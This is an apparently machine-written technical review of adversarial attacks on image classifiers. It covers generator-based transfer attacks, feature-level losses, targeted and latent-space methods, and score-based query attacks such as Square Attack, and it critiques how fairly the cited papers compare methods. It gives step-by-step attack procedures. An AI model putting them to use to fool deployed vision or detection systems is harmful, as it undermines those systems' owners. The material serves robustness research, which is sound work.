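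A later replication found smaller gains. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) trained generators on ImageNet against five convolutional networks and tested each on the other four. The average fooling rate was 76.5% with the relativistic loss and 73.5% with the method of Poursaeed and colleagues. When they used the chest X-ray classifier ChexNet as the surrogate, the relativistic loss did worse, at 50.0% against 59.0%, even though its main claimed advantage was transfer between unlike kinds of image.

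The targeted form has a different problem. It asks the generator to minimise

cross-entropy(a′, t) + cross-entropy(a, y)

The second term depends only on the original image and the frozen classifier, so its gradient with respect to the generator's parameters is zero. This leaves only the ordinary targeted loss.

### Losses on internal features

Nakka and Salzmann moved the loss away from the output. They had visualised the filters of several convolutional networks and found that the early layers respond to colours and edges, the last layers to whole objects, and the middle layers to textures that look similar from one network to the next. A perturbation that disrupts these shared middle-layer features should therefore transfer. Their method, LTP, maximises

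‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′)‖²

where f_ℓ(x) is the output of layer ℓ. The loss uses no labels, and the classifier's later layers play no part in it.

(The gradient of this loss is zero when x′ = x, because the distance is then at its minimum. A generator that starts by copying the image perfectly would learn nothing. LTP's generator redraws the whole image from random initial weights, so it starts far from a copy.)

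In the test on five networks, LTP reached a fooling rate of 86.8%, about ten points above the relativistic loss. The largest gains were on difficult pairs of surrogate and target. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, the fooling rate rose from 57.7% to 86.0%. LTP did not improve attacks on the surrogate, and with VGG-16 the rate fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.3%. The generator also outperformed a ten-step PGD attack with the same loss, so the improvement does not come from the loss alone.

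The loss doesn't use class labels, so it also suits attacks on models for other tasks. Nakka and Salzmann used generators trained against ImageNet classifiers to attack object detectors, at a budget of 16. The detectors' average precision score fell from 62.7 without an attack to 14.4 with the relativistic generators and 9.3 with LTP's.

The attacker must choose which layer to attack. Nakka and Salzmann tried about five blocks in each network and found that the best one did not depend on the victim, so one search per surrogate is enough. In VGG-16 they chose an early layer of the fourth convolutional block. They don't claim that their choices are optimal, and they suggest that attacking several layers together might work better.

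### One generator per neuron

LTP's loss covers a whole layer, but its generators disrupt only part of it. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined an LTP generator trained against VGG-16, where the attacked layer has 512 neurons (here, a neuron is a channel, the full grid of outputs from one filter). One neuron changed a great deal, a handful moderately, and 424 hardly at all. The most disrupted neurons all responded to circular textures, and the generator drew circular textures on every image.

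The squared distance may encourage this, because moving one channel by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while moving ten channels by 1 each adds only 10. But a related method, BIA, minimises the cosine similarity between the two sets of features and produced much the same circular pattern. Squaring therefore can't be the whole explanation. Nakka and Alahi suggest that disrupting many concepts in one image involves conflicting goals.

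Their method, NAT, therefore trains a separate generator for each neuron j, to maximise

‖f_ℓʲ(x) − f_ℓʲ(x′)‖²

All 512 generators were first trained briefly, on 3% of the ImageNet training images. The 40 that best fooled DenseNet-121 were then trained in full. The table averages their results over 41 ImageNet classifiers. Every generator used VGG-16 as its surrogate and a budget of 10.

| Training loss | Acts on | Average fooling rate |
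|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | output | 38% |
| Relativistic | output | 42% |
| BIA | middle layer | 43% |
| LTP | middle layer | 46% |
| NAT, top-ranked generator | one neuron | 61% |

The four older methods are within about eight points of each other, and only NAT is well ahead. Part of its lead may come from selection, because NAT's entry is the best of 512 candidates, while each other method had one generator per surrogate. The network used to rank the candidates is also one of the 41 victims. Nakka and Alahi point out that LTP and BIA also needed a second network to choose their layer, though from far fewer options.

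Repeating the ranking with VGG-16 itself, so that the attacker needs no second network, lowered the average rates for each family of victims by about two points or less. That test allowed all 40 generators to attack each image, so their order was unimportant and the result provides little evidence about the top-ranked generator alone.

Several generators can also attack the same image in turn. If an attack counts as successful when any one of ten generators succeeds, NAT's average rises to 77%. Some gain is inevitable with more attempts, so a fairer comparison would give the older losses ten generators each. The variety still seems useful, since no generator was the best against all 41 victims, although one was the best against 23.

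### Features learned without labels

All the surrogates so far had learned from labelled images. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, argue that labels discard much of what an image contains, because they reduce it to one category. Their attack, dSVA, uses two vision transformers trained without labels:

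- **DINO** learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, which favours overall shape.
- **MAE** learned to fill in hidden patches, which favours local texture.

The generator minimises the cosine similarity between the features of the original and altered images. For each transformer the loss is

cos(S ⊙ F(x), S ⊙ F(x′))

F stands for the features, S for a weight on each patch, and ⊙ for patch-by-patch multiplication. The weights come from the transformer's attention and are larger for patches it attends to more, which are usually in the foreground. The full loss is λ times the DINO loss plus (1 − λ) times the MAE loss, with λ = 0.5.

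An attack on a transformer layer can target several kinds of feature. Self-attention compares a query from each patch with a key from every patch to get weights, then uses those weights to mix a third set of vectors, the values. Wu and colleagues found that attacks on the layer's final output always transferred worst. Keys worked best for DINO and queries for MAE. Transfer generally improved with depth up to the tenth layer and dropped in the last layer.

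The tests used 12 victims (six convolutional networks, five transformer-based ones and one that uses neither convolution nor attention) and a budget of 10. The average fooling rate was 65% with DINO alone, 66% with MAE alone and 79% with both, so the two kinds of feature complement each other, though some of the gain may come from having a second surrogate. Poursaeed and colleagues had seen a small benefit of that kind when they trained against VGG-16 and VGG-19 together. The fooling rate on ResNet-152 was 54.1% with both, compared with 52.2% and 49.0% with each alone.

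In an ablation that changed only the features, those from DINO or MAE gave better transfer to every target model than those from a transformer trained with labels. The attention weights improved transfer with DINO or MAE alone and reduced it with the labelled transformer. When DINO and MAE were combined, the weights sometimes reduced transfer slightly. Wu and colleagues chose the layer, the kind of feature and λ by comparing average transfer to target models, so their final figures are somewhat optimistic.

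Their results for older methods complicate the case for feature losses. The averages below are over the same 12 victims.

| Surrogate | Relativistic loss, on the output | BIA, on a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45% | 52% |
| ResNet-152 | 51% | 53% |
| DenseNet-169 | 64% | 55% |
| Vision transformer, trained with labels | 76% | 26% |

The feature loss is better with VGG-19, slightly better with ResNet-152 and worse with the other two. Its performance collapses with the transformer, perhaps because BIA was designed for convolutional layers. With a transformer surrogate, the relativistic loss from 2019 comes within four points of dSVA and beats both single-network versions. Much of dSVA's lead over earlier generators therefore comes from replacing the convolutional surrogate. Which loss is best depends on the surrogate, so the ranking in the NAT table may hold only for VGG-16.

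### Losses for targeted attacks

Disrupting features can make a classifier give a wrong label, but it doesn't control which one. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) argues that earlier targeted losses relied on the boundaries between classes, which differ between classifiers. Its method, TTP, instead makes the altered images, as a group, resemble images of the target class.

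*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) writes the TTP loss as a sum of three terms. The main one compares the classifier's output p for an altered image with its output q for a real image of the target class, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions, in both directions. The two directions add up to

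Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)·log(pₖ / qₖ)

The second term applies the same comparison to randomly transformed copies of the altered images. The third measures how similar the altered images' outputs are to each other and compares this with the same measure for real target images.

The main term in TTP's loss is lowest when the classifier gives the altered image the same probabilities as a real image of the target class, whereas ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the target class gets all the probability. Suppose the target is "husky" and the classifier gives a real husky probabilities of 0.70 for husky, 0.25 for malamute and 0.05 for everything else. An altered image that gets 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 0.02 and a matching loss of 0.93. One that gets the same probabilities as the real husky has a cross-entropy of 0.36 and a matching loss of 0, so it is better by the matching loss but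 worse by cross-entropy. Baluja and Fischer's reranking also took the other classes into account, but it kept them in the order that suited the original image. TTP replaces that order with one typical of the target.

Another way to avoid relying on one classifier's boundaries is to make the surrogate change during training. M3D, short for "minimizing maximum model discrepancy", starts with two copies of the surrogate. As *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes it, the method drives the copies apart and attacks both at the same time. In outline, each round has two steps:

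1. Update the copies so that they disagree more about the generator's current images. They must keep classifying ordinary images correctly, since otherwise they could disagree just by becoming bad classifiers.
2. Update the generator so that both copies assign its images to the target class.

If a perturbation depends on a quirk of one set of weights, the copies can easily come to classify it differently, so the generator has to find another perturbation, which should depend less on any particular classifier. The two-classifier loss resembles the game in *Adversarial Example Games*, where a single classifier keeps adapting. In 2024, *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* ranked M3D as the strongest method for transferring targeted attacks, but classed both M3D and TTP as resource-intensive because they train on large amounts of extra data.

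### Searching a generative model's latent space

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses a generative model, a variational autoencoder, without training it to attack. The autoencoder compresses an image into a code and reconstructs the image from that code. The attack searches for a change to the code that fools the surrogate. The resulting perturbations are smooth and follow the content of the image, which, according to the paper, makes them closer to what convolutional networks and transformers have in common.

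With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average success rate was 6.5 points above the best earlier transfer attack. On one vision transformer, the success rate was 71.3%, a gain of 21.8 points. But the attacker has to run a new search for every image, which loses a generator's main advantage. A change to the code also has no fixed size in pixels, so the attacker needs a separate step to keep the image within a pixel budget.

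### Run times and training costs

The AdvGAN paper reports how long each attack takes to produce 1,000 adversarial images, once any training is over:

| Attack | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| AdvGAN | under 0.01 s |
| FGSM | 0.06 s |
| Optimisation, one image at a time | over 3 hours |

The generator is at least a million times as fast as the optimisation attack, which needs more than 10.8 seconds per image, but only about six times as fast as FGSM. If training took an hour, the generator would make up that time after about 330 images compared with the optimisation attack, but would need at least 60 million compared with FGSM. The better reason to train a generator instead of using a single-step attack is therefore to get a stronger attack, or to attack without access to the victim's gradients at the time.

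Times from different papers are hard to compare because larger images take longer. Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per image when attacking Inception-v3.

A new loss is used only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished generator, but it can make training much longer. NAT's first round took 15 minutes for each of 512 generators, or 128 hours, before the full training of the best 40. Nakka and Alahi did not try other layers because of this training time. Training doesn't always need more images, though. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests, LTP and the two output losses improved little beyond about 5,000 images, less than half a percent of the ImageNet training set.

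## How the generator's own architecture changes its strength

Most studies of training losses don't vary the generator's architecture, so they offer little guidance on which network an attacker should build. In 2017, Baluja and Fischer instead tried several generator architectures with the same objective, which penalises changes to the image and rewards the target class.

### Three generators for MNIST

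All three MNIST generators redraw the whole digit. The first has only fully connected layers, so every output pixel can depend on every input pixel. The second uses three convolutions followed by a fully connected layer. The third uses three convolutions followed by deconvolutions, which enlarge a small grid by writing a filter-sized patch of output for each input position. The table gives the share of digits that the classifier labelled as the target, averaged over ten targets. The last column gives how often the original label ranked second among the successes at β = 0.005.

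| Generator | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 | Original label second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Convolutions, then fully connected | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| Convolutions, then deconvolutions | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% | 96.6% |

The fully connected network had the highest success rate at every β, but it was the worst at keeping the original label as the target classifier's second-highest output. Both results would follow if it changed the digits more than the other networks did, but Baluja and Fischer did not report the distances between original and altered digits that would be needed to check this.

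The gap between designs also shrank when each generator received an extra input, the values in the classifier's second-to-last layer for the original digit. At β = 0.010, the three designs then scored 68.0%, 68.1% and 67.9%. One explanation is that the designs with convolutions had been worse at approximating how the classifier represents the digit, which the extra input supplies directly. But at β = 0.005 the extra input lowered two of the three scores, by 2.7 and 1.5 points. Extra information should not make an attack weaker, so retraining alone can probably change a score by a couple of points.

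### Five combinations for ImageNet

For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer built four networks to attack Inception ResNet v2:

- **Base-Deconv** starts with the victim's own first layers, including their trained weights, and adds deconvolutions.
- **Resize-Conv** shrinks and enlarges the grid by interpolation, with ordinary convolutions in between.
- **Conv-Deconv** uses new convolutions followed by deconvolutions.
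- **Conv-FC** uses convolutions followed by two very large fully connected layers.

They trained Base-Deconv both to output a perturbation and to re-encode the whole image, which makes five combinations. Each had four target classes.

| Generator | Parameters | Output | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | perturbation | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
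| Conv-FC | 233.7 million | perturbation | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Base-Deconv | 3.4 million | re-encoding | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Resize-Conv | 3.8 million | re-encoding | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Conv-Deconv | 12.8 million | re-encoding | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to strength here. The smallest network, Base-Deconv, was the best re-encoder on three of the four targets, while Conv-Deconv, with almost four times as many parameters, did worse on all four. But Base-Deconv was also the only network that started with trained layers, which came from the model under attack, and this gave it a big advantage in a short training run.

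The form of the output mattered more, since Base-Deconv did far better when it re-encoded the image than when it generated a perturbation. Among the perturbation generators, Conv-FC is almost 70 times as large as Base-Deconv and did much better, except on volcano, where it never succeeded. Base-Deconv also failed on volcano as a perturbation generator, but all three re-encoders did well, so the failure seems to come from the output form and not from a lack of capacity.

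Only Base-Deconv was used both to re-encode the image and to generate a perturbation, so only it allows a direct comparison of the two forms. Baluja and Fischer did not use Conv-FC as a re-encoder because its fully connected layers learned that task too slowly.

### How the layers shape the output

Deconvolutions left checkerboard patterns in the images from Base-Deconv and Conv-Deconv. Both networks contain a deconvolution with a 3×3 filter that moves two output pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap by one pixel along each axis. Output pixels along an axis therefore alternate between receiving two contributions and one. In two dimensions, each pixel receives four, two or one, in a regular grid. The network can compensate only by learning suitable weights.

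Resize-Conv avoids this problem because interpolation treats neighbouring pixels evenly. Interpolation also averages them, and Resize-Conv's images were very smooth. But some blur can help an attack. For their 2021 targeted attack, Naseer and colleagues passed the generator's output through a fixed 3×3 Gaussian blur and found that this strengthened the attack.

The re-encoders lose sharp edges because they downsample the image. Base-Deconv, for example, reduces a 299×299 image to a 35×35 grid, so each grid cell must encode a patch about 8.5 pixels wide, including the exact position of any edge in it.

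In Conv-FC, by contrast, the first fully connected layer reduces the image to 512 numbers. The second connects each of those numbers to each of the 268,203 output values with its own weight, which takes about 137 million weights. Before the final tanh, every perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the same 512 pictures, plus one fixed picture. This makes it easy for the network to draw the same large shape in the same place on every image, as it did with its piece of a soccer ball.

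Base-Deconv's perturbations were nearly as uniform, so fully connected layers are not necessary for uniformity. Baluja and Fischer suggest that the perturbations were confined to the edges and corners because a pattern there is less likely to disturb the ranking of the other classes. Another possible reason is that a deconvolution uses the same filter everywhere, and the zeros padded around the grid are one of its few sources of information about position.

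### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The ImageNet table is not a valid ranking of these designs because the generators had no common perturbation budget. They also trained on only a tenth of the ImageNet training images, so the scores partly measure how quickly each network learns.

Baluja and Fischer also chose one set of training settings for all five combinations, based on runs of only 1,600 steps with volcano as the target. Volcano was the best target for the re-encoders Resize-Conv and Conv-Deconv. On the other three targets, those two each average about 70%, while Conv-FC averages 81%. The apparent advantage of re-encoding therefore depends partly on the class they used for tuning.

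A fair comparison of generator architectures would use the same victim model, loss and training images for every design, and enforce the same perturbation budget on every output. Researchers would tune each design separately, on classes kept out of the test, and train it until it stopped improving. The generators would either all start from random weights or all start from trained ones. Training each design several times would show how much of any difference in attack strength is due to chance.

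An experiment by Wang and Yu meets several of these conditions. They trained four generators on CIFAR-10 against the same undefended ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/256 and 200,000 steps each. Two were encoder-decoder networks that differed only in width, with a base size of 8 or 64 filters. Instead of the image, the third generator received random noise and the fourth received the image's correct label. The table gives classifier accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The second classifier in the table has the same architecture as the first but different starting weights.

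| Generator | Classifier used in training | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.6% | 90.5% |
| Image input, 8 filters | 31.1% | 41.4% |
| Image input, 64 filters | 6.1% | 14.7% |
| Noise input | 45.3% | 58.7% |
| Label input | 11.2% | 23.3% |

Widening the generator made its attacks much stronger, and it helped against both classifiers. The wide generator was nearly as strong as ten-step PGD, which left the first classifier with 1.3% accuracy.

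The label generator is the surprising one. Once trained, it amounts to ten fixed patterns, one for each class, yet it beat the narrow generator by 20 points. The narrow generator has to work out what is in the image before it can choose a perturbation, and it may lack the capacity to do that well. (An attacker who uses the label generator needs to know the correct label.)

The benefit of width disappeared on a classifier trained with PGD examples, at least for generators trained on an undefended classifier. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy was 75.7% without an attack and between 74.6% and 75.5% under all four generators, with the wide one slightly weaker than the narrow one. Wang and Yu report only one result per generator. They also did not test widths above 64, so it is unclear where the gains stop.

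### U-Nets and ResNet generators

Poursaeed and colleagues compared two generator designs from earlier work on image-to-image translation, the U-Net and the ResNet generator. The U-Net copies the encoder's grids across to the decoder. The ResNet generator shrinks the image, processes the small grid with a series of blocks with skip connections, and enlarges it again. They say the ResNet generator did better in most of their experiments, but they don't give side-by-side figures.

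Poursaeed and colleagues still used the U-Net for their universal patterns under an L2 budget, and the ResNet generator under L-infinity. The L2 pattern with the bird in the corner and the evenly spread L-infinity pattern therefore came from different architectures as well as different budgets. They attribute the difference between the patterns to the budgets, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the budget from that of the architecture.

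One possible reason for the U-Net's weaker results is that its main advantage is preserving fine detail. These generators have much less detail to preserve, because they output a perturbation, which the attacker adds to the intact original image. The U-Net was faster, however, taking 133 milliseconds per image on 1024×512 street scenes, against 336 for the ResNet generator.

Later attacks often kept the ResNet generator. Wu and colleagues used the same one as the generative attacks they compared against, and *AIM* (2025) also builds on it. Using the same generator makes losses and surrogates easier to compare, but provides no new evidence about how the generator's architecture affects attack strength.

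### Generators that receive the target class

A generator that takes the target class as an input can replace a thousand separate ones. In 2019, Han, Dong and colleagues, in *Once a MAN*, introduced the multi-target adversarial network (MAN) and tried two ways of supplying the class:

- **Concatenation** represents the class as a list of zeros with a single one, copies that list to every position of the encoder's grid, and lets a convolution mix it with the image features.
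- **Recalibration** uses a small network to turn the class into one number between 0 and 1 for each channel, then multiplies the channel by that number.

To target all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the earlier approach needed 1,000 generators with 7.84 million parameters each and 120 million training steps in total. MAN needed one generator, with 8.55 or 10.74 million parameters, and 280,000 steps. With an L2 budget that allowed a root-mean-square change of 10 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, it still made its own surrogate predict the chosen class on 98% to 99% of images.

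Han and colleagues also compared MAN with ATN and with Poursaeed and colleagues' GAP for a single fixed target. They scaled every perturbation to the same L2 size and gave every generator 120,000 steps.

| Generator | Parameters | VGG-16 itself | VGG-16 to VGG-19 | ResNet-152 itself | ResNet-152 to ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATN | 7.84 million | 88.2% | 55.7% | 82.0% | 2.3% |
| GAP | 7.84 million | 99.9% | 70.8% | 99.7% | 73.5% |
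| MAN, concatenation | 10.74 million | 99.9% | 85.8% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| MAN, recalibration | 8.55 million | 99.9% | 71.8% | 99.7% | 77.6% |

Concatenation transferred best from VGG-16 but much worse than GAP from ResNet-152, so neither is better in general. The class input never changed in this test, so it carried no information and can't explain MAN's results, although Han and colleagues credit the extra guidance it provides. The differences must come from the extra layers, the loss or chance. ATN and GAP have the same parameter count, which matches none of Baluja and Fischer's ImageNet networks, so Han and colleagues probably ran both methods on one architecture. If so, the gap between the two methods' results comes from the losses and training settings.

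Training one generator on several target classes can improve transfer. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-32 as the surrogate and equal training, a generator for all ten classes made VGG-16 predict the target class for 67.7% of images, compared with 58.7% for single-target generators. A thousand classes seem to be too many for one generator. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) say in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* that the large number of targets badly hurts MAN's transfer, and that a later method, C-GSP, did better by splitting the classes into subsets and using a generator for each.

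Fang and colleagues changed the information the generator receives about each class. A class number doesn't indicate that a husky resembles a malamute, so they describe the target in words ("a photo of a" followed by its name) and convert the description into 512 numbers with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The encoder receives a compressed version of these numbers at several depths, and the decoder receives them in full through cross-attention, which lets image features draw on the text. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, this raised success on DenseNet-121 by 21.46% over earlier multi-target generators. The comparison includes both better class information and a new way of feeding it in, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

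### A generator that takes several steps

An ordinary generator produces its perturbation in one go, while PGD keeps revising. Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, combined the two by replacing AdvGAN's generator with a neural ordinary differential equation. In practice, a small network F computes a change to the image, and the generator applies it N times:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (T/N)·F(xₖ, tₖ)

Here T is 0.05, N is usually 5, and tₖ is the time at step k. F has six convolutional layers and doesn't downsample the image, which would lose detail. Four of the layers space out the inputs to each filter, which lets an output pixel depend on a 29×29 area of a 32×32 image. F has only about 113,000 weights, because every step reuses the same ones.

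The generator beat AdvGAN's when N was 3 or more, and the gains levelled off after N = 5. The table gives untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Every test used a perturbation budget of 15/255, but the generator in the last row was trained with a limit of 10/255.

| Generator | Training limit | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 15/255 | 97.1% | 92.6% | 45.6% | 34.7% |
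| NODE-AdvGAN | 15/255 | 97.5% | 93.8% | 45.6% | 40.6% |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 10/255 | 96.5% | 95.6% | 71.2% | 65.9% |

For transfer from VGG-16, the smaller training limit mattered far more than the new architecture. The new generator raised the average success rate across the five other classifiers by about 3 points, and the smaller limit raised it by another 21. Xie and colleagues found that the smaller limit also helped the original AdvGAN, but they left that combination out of their main tables. They also chose the loss weights using NODE-AdvGAN, which may have put the original AdvGAN at a disadvantage.

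The evidence for the new architecture is stronger in targeted attacks. With DenseNet-121 as both surrogate and victim, average success rose from 85.5% to 96.9%, and the altered images were closer to the originals. On ResNet-18 the average rose from 65.0% to 82.1%, but results varied widely by class: success rose from 9% to 94% for one target and fell from 74% to 41% for another. Repeated training runs would show how much of this variation is due to chance. The new generator takes 1.08 seconds for 10,000 images, which is nine times as long as AdvGAN's but still faster than FGSM.

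### Searching a pretrained image model

An attacker can also search the codes of an already trained image model. *Latent Transfer Attack* does this with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, taking 150 gradient steps per image. At each step it averages the surrogate's loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the image, and every tenth step it blurs the change to the code.

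*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) tested how a generator's training affects the attack by searching the latent codes of one architecture, StyleGAN2, for patches that fool face recognition. With random weights, the search failed even with full access to the victim model. With weights trained on cars, the patches fooled the surrogate model but transferred poorly. Only weights trained on faces produced patches that transferred better than those from an ordinary patch attack, so the architecture alone was not enough.

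Diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, offer a similar kind of prior. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) combines one with PGD and reports that the resulting changes contain more meaningful features than PGD's noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that such attacks tend to look more natural and remain effective. The comparison in *Latent Transfer Attack* is less favourable to DiffAttack, a diffusion-based method. It also includes P2FA and GI-FGSM, which are gradient attacks on pixels. The attacks use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the averages cover nine classifiers, including ResNet-50.

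| Attack | Average success | PSNR | LPIPS | Judged unaltered | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 25.9 dB | 0.32 | 19.2% | 0.5 |
| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.9 dB | 0.23 | 11.5% | 22.7 |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 23.3 dB | 0.12 | 57.0% | 68.4 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 22.3 dB | 0.23 | 19.0% | 38.1 |

The eight people in the user study judged 91.5% of clean images unaltered, so even DiffAttack's images were far from invisible.

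Latent Transfer Attack's lead isn't at an equal budget, because the attack can exceed its nominal L-infinity limit of 16/255. It penalises changes above that limit but doesn't prevent them. An image within the limit would have a PSNR of at least 24.05 dB. The attack's average was 22.3 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of almost 20 on the 0–255 scale, above the limit of 16. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, its average success rate was 98.4%, but the PSNR fell to 18.75 dB, a change of about 29. Setting the nominal budget anywhere from 4/255 to 32/255 barely affected the success rate, so the penalty did little to restrain the attack.

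Much of the excess comes from redrawing the image, a problem Baluja and Fischer's re-encoders also had. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack gives a PSNR of 26 dB, a change of about 13 per value. Larger changes can't explain the whole lead, because DiffAttack makes changes nearly as large and transfers much less well. But the comparison doesn't show that searching a latent space beats searching pixels at 16/255. Showing that would require clipping the finished images to the limit and testing them again.

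## What the attacker can do at each level of access

The generators described so far all learned from a classifier whose weights the attacker had. If that classifier is also the victim, the attacker has complete access. Often the attacker has much less. The table lists six cases, from the most access to the least.

| What the attacker has | Usual name | Typical attack | Cost per new image |
|---|---|---|---|
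| Weights and gradients | white-box | gradient steps on the image | tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes |
| Gradients during training only | semi-white-box | trained generator | one pass through the generator |
| Output scores | score-based | estimated gradients or random search | tens to thousands of queries |
| The top label only | label-only or decision-based | search along the decision boundary | thousands of queries or more |
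| No contact with the victim | transfer | any attack on a surrogate | no queries |
| No contact, and no knowledge of the training data or label set | cross-domain | generator trained on other images | no queries |

The last four rows are all black-box attacks. A surrogate can help in any of them, and several of the strongest query attacks use one.

### Weights and gradients

An attacker who has the victim model's weights can run PGD or any other gradient attack on each image. If the classifier is undefended, using a generator instead makes the attack faster but hardly any stronger.

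White-box access also lets the attacker read the victim network's internal values. Baluja and Fischer, for example, fed values from the victim's second-to-last layer to their three MNIST generators. The figures below are averages over the three designs, with and without these values as extra input. "Original label second" is the share of successful attacks in which the original label ranked second.

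| β | Success, image only | Success, with hidden values | Original label second, image only | Original label second, with hidden values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 65.8% | 68.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.005 | 81.4% | 80.4% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.2% | 93.6% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

The hidden values barely changed the success rate, but they improved second-place accuracy for every design at every β. Baluja and Fischer suspect that the values act as hints about how the victim ranks the other classes. The victim computes the values from the image, so they add no new information and at most save the generator some work. Using them also requires the attacker to run the victim's layers on every new image, which a generator normally avoids.

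### Gradients during training only

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* introduced the term "semi-white-box" for an attack that needs the victim network's gradients to train the generator but no access to the victim afterwards. An attacker could be in this position after losing access to a system, or after downloading a public network that a company also uses.

The attacker can keep using the trained generator after losing access to the victim's weights. The attacker also needs no trial queries, which the victim's owner could count or block.

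However, the owner can retrain the classifier, which removes most of what the attacker gained from earlier access if the attack depends heavily on one set of weights. One of Baluja and Fischer's generators succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the classifier it had trained on, but on only 15.7% against a classifier with the same architecture and different starting weights.

### Output scores: estimating the gradient

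A score-based attacker sends images to the victim and gets back a score for each class. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines the attacker's task as finding a misclassified image within the perturbation budget, using at most n queries (the query budget).

The scores let the attacker compute the loss L but not its gradient. One family of attacks estimates the gradient as follows:

1. Draw a random direction u, with one entry per pixel value.
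2. Move the image a small distance σ in that direction and query the victim.
3. Compare the new loss with the old one, and weight u by the difference.
4. Average over q directions, then take a step as PGD would.

In symbols,

estimated gradient = (1/q) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)] / σ · uᵢ

Estimating the gradient from queries is difficult because an image has so many pixel values. For an image with n pixel values, q directions at right angles to each other capture on average q/n of the gradient's squared length. For a 224×224 colour image, 100 queries capture about 0.07%. Measuring the whole gradient one value at a time would take 150,529 queries, whereas an attacker with the weights gets it from one backward pass. Attacks such as Bandits therefore restrict the search to coarse patterns, which have far fewer values to estimate.

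### Output scores: random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped gradient estimation altogether. Their L-infinity attack, which later became the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe moves each colour up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, which is about 50 pixels on a side at 224×224.
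3. For each colour, set the whole square to either ε above the original image or ε below it.
4. Query the victim. Keep the change if it reduces the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out, halving the square's area at set points along the way.

Changing pixels in squares suits attacks on convolutional networks. A filter responds most strongly when every pixel it covers has changed, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square has the most positions where the filter fits entirely inside. In tests on ResNet-50, changing squares instead of scattered pixels cut the average number of queries from 339 to 73.

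The table compares three attacks at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255), with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the average number of queries, with the failure rate in brackets.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits (estimates gradients) | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
| SignHunter (estimates only their signs) | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
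| Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |

Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so its initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. On average, the attack needed about six times as many queries on Inception-v3 as on VGG-16.

Average query counts usually include only successful attacks, which can make a weak attack look efficient. Under an L2 budget on Inception-v3, the SimBA attack averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all solved, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

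A surrogate can further reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, and found that score-based attacks that used a surrogate were the most query-efficient. It also found that ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resisted query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so self-attention isn't necessary for this resistance. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that such query counts don't account for training the surrogate.

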